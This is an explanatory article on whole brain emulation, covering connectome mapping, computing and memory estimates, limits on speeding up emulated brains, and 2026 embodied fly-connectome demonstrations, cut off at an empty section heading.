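# How emulated brains could be sped up, edited and improved, and whether the process could run away

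## What is an emulated brain, and how close is one?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Popular writing often calls this "mind uploading". To make one, researchers would scan a brain, work out how its parts interact, and run the result as software. Nobody has done this for a human or any other mammal, and the largest complete wiring map so far comes from a fruit fly. People have still written about the idea for decades, mostly because of what would follow if it worked. A software mind could run faster than a living one, and people (or the mind itself) could copy it, alter it and connect it to new senses and machines.

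### From a brain to a file

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) divides the work of emulating a brain into three steps. In the first, researchers record neurons in a living animal, either with electrodes, which pick up the electrical signals of hundreds to thousands of cells, or with microscopes and fluorescent molecules that light up when a neuron is active. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and watch how the others respond. This shows which neurons drive which, whereas recording alone shows only which ones tend to fire together.

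The second step needs a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses (the junctions through which neurons pass signals).

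In the third step, modellers turn each neuron into a set of equations. One of the simplest models, the integrate-and-fire neuron, adds up its inputs and sends out a pulse, called a spike, when the total passes a threshold. More elaborate models track the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. All of them contain adjustable numbers, such as how quickly a neuron recovers after firing, which modellers set so that the output matches the recordings from the first step. They hold back some recordings to test the finished model, and they can also give it a simulated body and compare its movements with the animal's.

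The resulting file would list the neurons and their types, the connections between them and the strength of each connection. It would also have to include the starting state of every part and the rules by which activity changes the connection strengths, which the brain needs in order to learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* likens reading out the connections and their strengths to knowing the weights of an artificial neural network. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap on which most later work builds, estimated that a fairly simple version of the file for a human brain would take up 8,000 terabytes. They assumed 10^15 connections and 8 bytes for each, half for where the connection leads and half for its current state.

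Emulating a brain does not require a theory of intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the builders need a full inventory of the brain's small parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, and that they could have both without learning how the parts produce thought. The economist Robin Hanson made the same point earlier, in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), by comparing emulation to moving software to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the software, provided he understands the language it is written in.

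### Emulation and simulation

An emulation reproduces the internal causes of a system's outputs, at some chosen level of detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. A simulation only has to match the outputs, by whatever internal means. The difference matters for everything people hope to do with a model of a brain, though many writers use the two words interchangeably.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions and produce convincing new entries. But a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent something plausible, while an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory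 or report that there was none. By this standard, even a convincing chatbot imitation of a dead relative is a simulation.

Sandberg and Bostrom's definition requires only that an emulation stay within the range of things the original brain might have done, given the brain's own noise. They point out that even a system of three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences growing into large ones, so a copy would soon behave differently from the original.

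Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a minimum standard for calling a model an emulation. They grade models on the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the ability of connections to change, the realism of each neuron, the chemical signals that adjust whole circuits, and the size of the time steps. A "whole brain" model must include at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets the standard is only a candidate, and how faithfully it matches the real brain is measured separately.

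### How much detail, and how much computing

The largest unknown in the subject is whether the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning a level below which the fine detail stops mattering to what happens above it. They accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. Computers have scale separation, so one can reproduce a program's behaviour from its ones and zeros and ignore the electrons. Turbulent water does not, so to predict its large swirls one has to follow the small ones too.

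Their roadmap sets out eleven levels, from broad functional modules down to quantum physics. It gives no computing estimates for the top two levels or the bottom one. The estimates below are for running a human brain in real time at the other eight.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 |
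| 4 | Spikes of single neurons, changing state of synapses | 10^18 | 8,000 |
| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 | 10^6 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 | 10^7 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes sit in the cell | 10^30 | 10^9 |
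| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 |

The arithmetic behind these figures is simple multiplication. For level 5, Sandberg and Bostrom divide the brain's neurons into 10^15 small compartments, allow 1,000 operations to update each one, and update them 10,000 times a second, which gives 10^22. They call the numbers order-of-magnitude guesses and "quite debatable". (The factors that they list for level 4 actually multiply to 10^19, ten times the total they print.)

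The roadmap grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, where participants in an informal poll settled on levels 4 to 6. Two people hoped that a coarser level would do, and two thought that level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. So estimates for a human emulation usually range from 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second, a factor of ten million. Any claim about how cheaply or how fast an emulation could run depends on how many operations it would actually need.

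More recent figures agree with the lower end. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, estimates that a simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations a second. For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, that comes to roughly 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second. It remains open whether such simple neurons would be enough.

### Where things stand in 2026

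Mapping has made the most progress. Researchers published the first connectome, the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*, in 1986. The next large steps were maps of a fruit fly larva with about 3,000 neurons, in 2023, and of an adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000, in 2024. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of the fly's nervous system. *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026) puts it at around 160,000 neurons. In September, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system.

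The map of the male fly covers the brain and the nerve cord, joined through an intact neck, so one can trace a path from the eyes to the legs. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), by two Google researchers who worked on the map, reports over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, the most neurons in any complete map so far. Even with AI doing much of the tracing, the job took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, one of the laboratories that led the project. A human brain has about half a million times as many neurons as the fly.

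Researchers have reconstructed only fragments of mammalian brains. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. A human sample of similar size contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

The cost of mapping is falling quickly, though. Zanichelli and colleagues put the original worm map at $16,500 per neuron in today's money and recent work on larval zebrafish at roughly $100. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of their findings, projects about $1 by 2030. A human map would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 a neuron and $86 billion at $1, which a few governments could pay. For the mouse, with 70 million neurons, a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, put the cost of proofreading alone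 at $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough for a mouse map, thanks to a gel that swells tissue until ordinary light microscopes can resolve its synapses, protein labels that colour each neuron differently, and automatic proofreading. That is about $1.40 a neuron, so he is already assuming most of the fall that the summary projects for 2030.

Recording neural activity is much further behind, and no comparable drop is in sight. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once with single-neuron resolution. The best efforts that Zanichelli and colleagues found cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, for minutes or hours, usually in an animal that cannot move freely and at sampling rates too slow to catch individual spikes. In mice, microscopes can follow a million neurons about 20 times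 a second, which gives 20 million readings a second. Schons estimates a whole mouse brain would need 14 billion readings a second.

The gap matters because a map alone leaves most of a model's adjustable numbers unset. Electron microscopy shows that two neurons touch, but reveals little about the molecules that decide how strongly one affects the other. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the 2007 workshop, objected that the roadmap dealt almost entirely with scanning structure. In *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he said it neglected "system identification", the problem of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. The worm supports his objection, since its wiring has been public for forty years and there is still no good emulation of it. Schons argues that a worm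 is unusually hard to record because its head swings by nearly twice its own diameter each second as it crawls. That may well be right, but it still means the problem is the same missing data.

Existing models are partial. Worm models in simulated bodies reproduce particular behaviours, and a model built on the female fly connectome predicts how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. Larger projects have had to guess at the wiring. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a detailed virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex, but nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the simulation cannot match that of any actual mouse. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The wiring came from a brain scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show a single cell. The model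 had a fifth to a tenth of the real number of synapses and ran at 1/120 of natural speed. Sandberg and Bostrom's more hopeful forecast was that by 2019 a million dollars would buy enough computing power to simulate a spiking human brain in real time.

Forecasts of the first real emulations deserve some caution for the same reason. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience centre in Seattle, reported estimates of three to eight years for a full zebrafish or fly emulation and a few decades for a human one. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting an invertebrate emulation. Eighteen years later the attempt is still under way, though the field has always been small. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

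### The advantages claimed for software minds

Hanson's 1994 essay framed the later discussion. He supposed that emulation might arrive before anyone could write human-level AI from scratch. Several later authors also took this possibility seriously, though AI has since moved far ahead of emulation. He wrote that emulated people, unlike other people, could run at many times human speed, live in artificial or virtual bodies, and keep backups against accidents. He thought the most important difference was that they could be copied, with each copy ready to work immediately. He expected this to lower wages and increase the population.

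*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) moved from copying emulations to improving them. Anyone who can save a mind's state and run it again can also alter thousands of copies in different ways, keep those that perform best and delete the rest. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveyed such ideas for AI systems as well as emulations, and added the design of new mental modules and new senses. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware, including speed and storage, and five in software, including ease of editing and copying. AI Impacts reprints the list in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

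Not everything on these lists applies equally to an emulated brain. Bostrom notes that digital minds could swap memories as files only if they stored memories in a common format, which first-generation emulations would not do. Sotala expects emulations to find it harder to improve themselves than a purpose-built AI would, because a mind has to understand its own design to know which changes make sense. Emulation is attractive because people could copy a brain without understanding it, but then nobody would know how the resulting software works.

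## How much faster than a living brain could an emulation run?

Claims that emulated minds would think very fast often start from a comparison between neurons and computer chips. Bostrom, in the list that AI Impacts reprints, says biological neurons peak at about 200 Hz (200 spikes a second), while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz (two billion ticks a second), which is ten million times faster. The two rates measure different things, so their ratio doesn't give the speed-up an emulation could reach, meaning the seconds of brain activity it computes per second of real time.

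A neuron's voltage keeps changing between spikes, so a model has to keep recalculating it. Most simulations update every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 times per second of brain time. A 2 GHz processor that completed an update on every clock tick would therefore run one neuron 200,000 times faster than a living one, which is a fiftieth of Bostrom's ratio. In practice an update takes many ticks. Schons estimates that a simple model neuron needs one to ten million operations per second of brain time, which is 100 to 1,000 operations per update. At one operation per tick, the speed-up would be 200 to 2,000 times, and only if every neuron had its own processor.

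In a large model, each circuit has to update many neurons, so the speed-up is much smaller than the chip's clock rate suggests. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) ran the 166,700 neurons of the male fly's nervous system on a single inexpensive chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture. The chip's clock ticks 80 million times a second, 400,000 times the peak rate of a neuron. But the chip has only 42 lanes for updating neurons, so each lane has to serve about 4,000 of them, and the chip also has to deliver their spikes. Simulating 100 milliseconds of the fly's activity took 87 milliseconds on average, a speed-up of 1.15 over the living fly.

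Bostrom draws a narrower conclusion from the ratio. He argues that because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can take at most about a hundred sequential steps, so the brain has to do many things in parallel. Many useful algorithms can't be split up that way, and a digital mind that could also run those quickly would have an advantage. This is a reason to give a mind new abilities, but we can't infer from it how fast a copy of an existing brain would run.

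### Computing power

The simplest limit on an emulation's speed is the computing power available divided by the power needed to run it in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model of spiking neurons needs 10^18 operations for each second of brain activity, so a machine that performs 10^20 operations a second could run it at 100 times real time. If the emulation also has to track ion channels and needs 10^22 operations, the same machine takes 100 seconds to simulate a second of thought. At 10^25, the top of the usual range, it takes more than a day.

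Existing machines can already reach this speed, at least in theory. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical peak of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors built by the AI company xAI, at over 10^20 low-precision operations a second. The supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74 × 10^18 operations a second at higher precision. If the simplest kind of emulation were good enough, and if brain models could use the full power of such machines, existing hardware could run a human mind much faster than real time.

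Brain models use very little of that power, however. The largest so far, *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. It sustained 24.4 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly 1% of the hardware's combined peak of about 2.2 × 10^18. A simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer used less than 2% of that machine's capacity. If an emulation also managed only 1%, the 10^20 machine in the example would deliver 10^18 useful operations a second, and the emulation would run in real time instead of a hundred times faster.

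Software can recover some of the loss by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, instead of recalculating every synapse at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when many neurons fire at once, so the speed of a brain model depends on how active the brain is.

### Communication

A second limit is the time signals take to travel between processors. Suppose neurons on different processors must exchange spikes every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and each exchange takes a microsecond. The machine can then make at most a million exchanges a second, which cover 100 seconds of brain time, so the emulation can run at no more than 100 times real time. Extra computing power wouldn't raise this limit. In general, the maximum speedup is the brain time between exchanges divided by the real time each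 exchange takes.

A delay of one microsecond is realistic. Feng and colleagues measured 1.07 microseconds for a single hop across LineShine's network, which would cap the speed-up at about 93 times. If a message needed three hops in succession, the cap would fall to about 31 times.

The assumption about how often neurons must exchange spikes is easier to relax, because signals in a brain take time to arrive and a simulator can use that delay. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a fly model in which every spike takes 1.8 milliseconds to reach its target. The software version updated neurons every 0.1 milliseconds but exchanged spikes only once per millisecond. If each exchange takes one microsecond, a 1.8-millisecond delay allows a speed-up of up to 1,800 times. In CerebroSim, delays range from one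 time step to 354, with an average of 76, and the program sends the less urgent spikes while the processors are still calculating. The shortest delays therefore set the tightest limit, which designers can ease by keeping closely connected neurons on the same chip.

The speed of light sets a harder limit. At a million times real time, a delay of 1.8 milliseconds shrinks to 1.8 nanoseconds, in which light travels 54 centimetres. For a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the distance is only 3 centimetres. A very fast brain would therefore have to be small, or at least have its quickest connections packed closely together. Bostrom points out that a digital brain could be enormous and still work as a single unit because electronic signals are so much faster than nerve impulses, which is true of a brain that thinks at human speed.

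### Why more processors help less and less

Some work can't be shared out among processors at all, such as waiting for the slowest processor to finish a step before starting the next. Amdahl's law gives the effect on speed. If a fraction f of a program can run in parallel, then n processors finish it faster than one processor by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

Suppose that 99% of the work in each step can be shared. With 100 processors the program runs about 50 times faster than on one, with 1,000 about 91 times, and with a million just under 100 times. The remaining 1% takes as long as ever, so the gain can never exceed 100. (This is a gain over a single processor, which may itself be far slower than real time.)

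Sotala adds the computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people who get more processors usually tackle a bigger problem, and that mostly the parallel part grows. Brain simulation has developed this way. When Feng and colleagues enlarged their model along with the machine, from 144 nodes (separate computers within the system) to 18,432, the simulation kept 91% of its efficiency. Speeding up a fixed model by adding nodes was harder. They ran half a brain on 2,304 nodes, then 9,216, then 18,432, and by the last step efficiency had fallen to 71% because the processors finished their calculations before the messages arrived. The last doubling of nodes made the simulation only about 1.5 times faster.

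So it is easier to run a bigger brain at the same speed than to run the same brain faster. Sotala suggests that a mind with extra parallel computing power might gain something like a larger working memory, or follow more trains of thought at once, without thinking any faster.

### Memory and energy

Delivering a spike takes very little arithmetic. The processor looks up a synapse, reads its strength and adds that number to the target neuron's input. Fetching the data takes most of the time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that over the past two decades, the peak computing speed of hardware has grown 3-fold every two years, the rate at which it can read memory only 1.6-fold, and the rate at which chips can exchange data only 1.4-fold. They consider memory capacity and the links between chips, rather than processing power, to be the main hardware obstacles to models of mammalian brains.

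Sandberg and Bostrom's 8,000-terabyte file for a human brain is nearly all synapse data. So if each neuron fires once a second, which is within the normal resting range for human cortex, the machine has to read the whole file once for every second of brain time. The fast memory on the LineShine nodes that CerebroSim used can supply about 147,000 terabytes a second, enough to run the brain at roughly 18 times real time. But that memory holds only about 1,200 terabytes, so most of the file would have to sit in slower memory.

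Ye faced the same problem on a small scale. The fly's neuron states were slightly too large to fit on the chip, and keeping them in external memory would have required moving 17 gigabytes a second, nearly seven times what the connection could carry. Ye compressed each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24 to make them fit. In a test of the compressed model, average firing rates barely changed, but only 42% of individual spikes matched those of the uncompressed version. Whether an emulation could tolerate that mismatch depends on how much detail matters, which is unsettled.

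Power use also rises with speed, since a mind that runs 100 times faster handles 100 times as many spikes per second. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) cites a small graphics processor that used 0.3 microjoules for each spike arriving at a synapse, a good result at the time. At that rate, an emulated brain with 10^15 synapses and one spike per neuron per second would draw 300 megawatts in real time, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain. A hundredfold speed-up would take 30 gigawatts, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. Newer chips should do better, but hardware would have to become far more efficient before anyone could run many fast minds.

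Slowing a model down doesn't necessarily save energy, because a computer draws power even when it is doing little. According to the same paper, an earlier run on SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small processors for simulating neurons, was inefficient partly because it ran 20 times slower than real time, so the machine had to stay on longer.

### Speeds that researchers have measured

The table compares models of very different sizes. Most of the figures for flies and small pieces of cortex come from Ye's survey of earlier systems. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported the mouse result, and Zanichelli and colleagues give the figures for the two largest models. The K computer run with 1.86 billion neurons appears in *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), and the last row comes from *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019).

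| Model | Neurons | Hardware | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain | 140,000, simple | Ordinary processor | 1/14 to 1/4.4 |
| Fly brain | 140,000, simple | 12 Loihi 2 chips | 1/5.8 to 18.5 |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | 166,700, simple | One rewirable chip | 1.15 |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000, simple | SpiNNaker | 1 |
| Cortical microcircuit | 77,000, simple | 35 rewirable chips | 20 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million, detailed | Fugaku | 1/32 |
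| Large spiking network | 1.86 billion, simple | K computer | 1/2,482 |
| Human-scale cerebellum | 68 billion, simple | K computer | 1/578 |
| Human-scale brain | 86 billion, simple | 14,012 graphics processors | 1/119 to 1/65 |
| Networks on BrainScaleS | Up to 180,000 per wafer, simple | Analog circuits | 1,000 to 10,000 |

None of the large models runs as fast as real time. CerebroSim can't be placed in the table because Feng and colleagues report how long the runs took (nearly 50 minutes of calculation in one series) but not how much brain activity they simulated.

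The cortical microcircuit is a standard test model of the network beneath about a square millimetre of the cortex's surface. It has realistic numbers of neurons and synapses, but the connections are random within rules set by cell type. SpiNNaker ran it in real time in 2019. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) showed that a conventional computer could run it faster than real time, and in 2023 the system of 35 rewirable chips ran it at 20 times real time. This is the clearest case of a fixed model getting faster, but reaching that speed took specialised hardware, and the model has fewer neurons than a fly.

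The speed of the fly simulation depends heavily on how active the brain is. Wang and colleagues ran it on Loihi 2, an Intel neuromorphic chip, whose circuits are laid out like a network of neurons, with memory next to each processor. They first simulated a taste of sugar, which activated only about 0.3% of the neurons, and then made all the neurons fire at set rates of up to 40 times a second. The simulation ran faster when there was less activity, which explains the hundredfold range in the table. Ye's chip also slowed down, falling behind real time when an all-white image was held in front of the model's eyes. It then took 108 milliseconds to simulate 100. An emulated mind on such hardware would presumably also slow down when its brain was busiest, unless its owners kept spare capacity.

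The mouse cortex model includes much more detail. The neuroscientist Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it, told GeekWire that each neuron was "a large tree of interacting compartments", with hundreds in each tree. He called a slowdown of 32 times impressive for a model of its size, and said that detailed models often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. The model had no plasticity, the process by which connections between neurons change as an animal learns.

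Most of the digital models in the table leave out lasting learning, and some of the methods that made them fast would not work with it. CerebroSim can save memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed whenever a neuron fires instead of storing them, which cuts memory use to 22% of the original. This works only because the synapses were random. A real person's synapses hold that person's memories, so the machine would have to store and update each one. Wang and colleagues fitted the whole fly brain onto 12 chips by letting connections of equal strength share an entry in memory, which works as long as the strengths never change. The same hardware would therefore probably run a true emulation more slowly than it ran these models.

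Comparisons with other software can also mislead. *Syn2Logic* (2026) describes chips designed around the roundworm's nervous system that run 392 to 143,971 times faster than software simulators, but some of those simulators may run much slower than a real worm's nervous system.

### Hardware that is fast by nature

BrainScaleS, developed in Europe, builds each neuron as a small electrical circuit whose voltage rises and falls as a neuron's does, instead of calculating that voltage step by step. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) explains that the transistors and capacitors in these circuits charge and discharge far more quickly than a cell membrane, so the system runs about 10,000 times faster than biology. One second on the machine therefore covers nearly three hours of brain activity. The later version, BrainScaleS-2, runs 1,000 times faster than biology and has built-in processors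 that can change the synapses as it runs. Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues (2019), in *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate*, recommend it for long experiments and for repeating the same experiment many times.

This is the best evidence that networks of neuron-like parts can run thousands of times faster than brains, and the hardware avoids the problem of one processor serving thousands of neurons. But the networks are much smaller than a human brain. A wafer, the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make chips, holds up to 180,000 of these neurons but only 40 million synapses, or about 220 per neuron. A human brain with 10^15 synapses would need 25 million wafers, while the system described in 2017 had 20.

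The circuits also have a fixed pace. According to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015), they cannot produce the slow changes that a system needs to interact with its surroundings in real time. A mind built this way could not slow down to talk to someone, although its owners could presumably pause it between sentences. Manufacturing is also imperfect, so no two circuits behave exactly alike. *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022) describes adjusting individual circuits to compensate. Copying a particular person's brain would then mean calibrating every neuron and synapse on each new machine, whereas a digital emulation would behave the same on any machine.

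### One fast mind or many slow ones

Computing power that could run one mind faster than real time could instead run several minds. If an emulation needs 10^18 to run in real time, the 10^20 machine could run one mind at 100 times real time, a hundred minds at real time, or ten thousand at a hundredth of real time. If computing power were all that mattered, each choice would produce a total of 100 years of subjective time (time as the minds experience it) per calendar year.

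Hanson, in *The Age of Em* (2016), expects the cost of running an emulation to rise roughly in proportion to its speed over a wide range. Because a brain does so much in parallel, twice as many processors, each handling half as many neurons, could run it twice as fast. Beyond some point the work would no longer divide so neatly, and cost would rise faster than speed. The typical emulation in his scenario runs about a thousand times faster than a human. That speed is compatible with the communication limit if exchanges take a microsecond and the shortest delays between processors are at least a millisecond. But it would need 10^21 operations a second per mind, even if simple model neurons are enough. It would also need computers that waste far less of their power when running brain models than today's do.

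Every mind needs its own 8,000 terabytes of memory, however fast it runs. One mind at 100 times real time needs that much, a hundred minds at real time need 800,000 terabytes, and ten thousand slow ones need 80 million. Very slow minds would therefore cost more per subjective year than Hanson's proportional rule implies, because their owners would be paying for memory that mostly sits idle. Communication, however, would cost less for many slow minds than for one fast mind, because separate minds don't have to exchange spikes and can run on distant machines with slow connections. The cheapest speed would lie between these extremes and depend on the relative prices of memory, processors and networks.

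The kind of work matters as well. A hundred people can translate a hundred books at once, but they can't write the last chapter of a novel before somebody has written the first. Amdahl's law applies to teams as it does to processors. If 90% of a project can be divided up, a hundred copies working at human speed finish it in about a ninth of the time one person would need, while a single mind running 100 times faster finishes it in a hundredth. Sotala calculates that even a mind only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month of thinking every year. For purely mental work, an owner who can afford either should usually prefer the fast mind, as long as nothing in the project has to wait for the outside world.

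## What would virtual bodies and tools add, and what would a slow world hold back?

An emulated human brain without eyes, ears or muscles would be like a completely paralysed person with no senses, however fast it ran. It would also lack signals even a paralysed person gets from inside the body, such as hunger and a heartbeat. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore say that giving a brain model a body includes supplying the hormones and other chemical signals the brain expects, as well as sight, sound and movement.

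Some of the circuits that control behaviour are outside the brain. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of how a fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The map shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour, which challenges the idea that one centre controls everything. A model of the brain alone leaves out some of these circuits, so something else has to perform their functions.

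An emulation may not need a complete body, though. A virtual interface, the software that supplies its sensory input and turns its output into action, could connect it to a cartoon body, a robot or a text window.

### The loop between brain and world

Suppose an emulated person reaches for a virtual cup. The program running the virtual world calculates what light would reach each eye. The interface turns this into activity in the optic nerves, which have about a million fibres each, and the brain model runs for a few milliseconds. The interface then reads the motor neurons and calculates how hard each muscle would pull. The arm moves, the view changes, and the cycle starts again. The person needs to see and feel the arm move in order to correct a reach that is going wrong.

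The virtual world has to keep pace with the brain. If the two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds of brain time, an emulation at 1,000 times real time needs an exchange every 15 microseconds. The extra computing should be small compared with the brain's. A current games console performs about 10^13 operations a second, a hundred-thousandth of what even the simplest kind of human emulation would need. The harder problem, best tested so far in flies, is knowing which neurons to activate, how strongly, and what the resulting activity means.

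### Eon's fly and the worm that walked

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and starts to eat. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the company built it from published parts. The brain is a model of about 140,000 simple neurons, wired according to the female fly connectome. The body is a physics model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

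The two exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. When the fly touches sugar, the program activates its taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in its antennae. The program then reads a few output neurons. Two of them steer, another sets the walking speed, and others trigger grooming or feeding.

Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turn the brain model's commands, such as "go left", into leg movements. The engineers chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. But a fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, and the model reads only a handful. The company calls the simulated fly's vision "decorative" because what it sees barely affects what it does. Hunger and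 learning are largely missing.

So the loop is closed for taste and touch, but people built much of it by hand. The same brain model had already produced feeding and grooming signals without a body. Adding the body shows that those signals can drive a simulated animal, but gives little evidence about whether a real fly's nervous system would drive it the same way.

*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a lifelike body can be misleading. The researchers connected the 302-neuron connectome of a roundworm, an animal without legs, to a virtual fly. They randomly wired 148 sensors in the fly's body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. They then trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs, rewarding it for matching the movements of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, though the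 worm's own connections were left unchanged.

All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain. Researchers could test any such model by scrambling the connectome's wiring and repeating the training. If the behaviour doesn't get worse, it didn't depend on how the connectome was wired.

Brunton released the study in response to Eon's announcement that it had "uploaded" a fly. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that any random network connected to the same body in this way might produce a walking fly. According to the article, Eon used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to join the parts, but the company describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the realistic walk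 came from training, so it is not evidence that the brain model is accurate. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that it was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

### Games and robots in September 2026

The map of the male fly, published on 3 September 2026, made more ambitious attempts possible because it includes the nerve cord and its motor neurons. Within days, programmers had connected models based on the map to video games. Gizmodo (2026) describes a model by the software engineer Alex Wormuth that plays the shooting game *Doom*. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, the program converts neural activity into game controls, and damage to the player activates two dopamine cells as a training signal. Another model controls Mario, who jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls. *A Digital Fly Brain Has Taken Over the Internet*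 (Ferreira, 2026) also describes attempts at parallel parking, bitcoin trading and cutting a doner kebab.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played *Beat Saber*, a game of hitting blocks in time to music, had been overtrained on one song. It made little use of what it saw and couldn't play other songs. Other projects trained a flexible program to interpret the connectome's output, or adjusted the connectome's connection strengths until the output was right. Both methods can produce good play from a poor model of a fly, as the digital sphinx had shown with walking.

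Mineault traces the difficulty to numbers missing from a wiring map, including how long each signal takes to arrive. Modellers have to guess them, borrow them from other experiments or fit them by training. He calls a working loop through an intact connectome "a research-grade problem". Some of the programmers were just as careful in describing their simulations. The description file for *Neural Canvas* (2026), an online fly simulation, says that its neural activity drives "crafted, illustrative movements" and that it is not a validated emulation.

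*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project in which a fly model with all 166,700 neurons drives a small walking robot. A webcam serves as its eyes. The robot's motion sensors send readings 100 times a second, which the program feeds into the fly's senses of balance and leg position. The Doom and Mario programs have no such feedback from a body. On a graphics processor, the model runs at 1.46 times real time, fast enough to control the robot as it moves.

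However, the model's visual system doesn't work. In a real fly, the first few layers of visual cells communicate through smooth changes in voltage, not spikes. When they are simulated as spiking neurons, they fall silent after the first stages, and the neurons further along fire at the same low rate regardless of the camera input. The builder therefore used ordinary computer-vision software to detect motion and fed the result directly to the fly's motion-detecting neurons. The wiring then gave sensible results. Motion in one direction made the left steering neuron fire 26 times a second and the right one only twice. An approaching object strongly activated the neuron that triggers escape.

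The model has another fault, not visible in the game footage: about 410 cells involved in smell and memory switch on after almost any stimulus and never switch off, because the simulated neurons don't tire. An emulated person with a fault like this might have something like a permanent seizure. A convincing loop therefore needs accurate internal brain activity as well as accurate movements.

### Tools, new senses and links between minds

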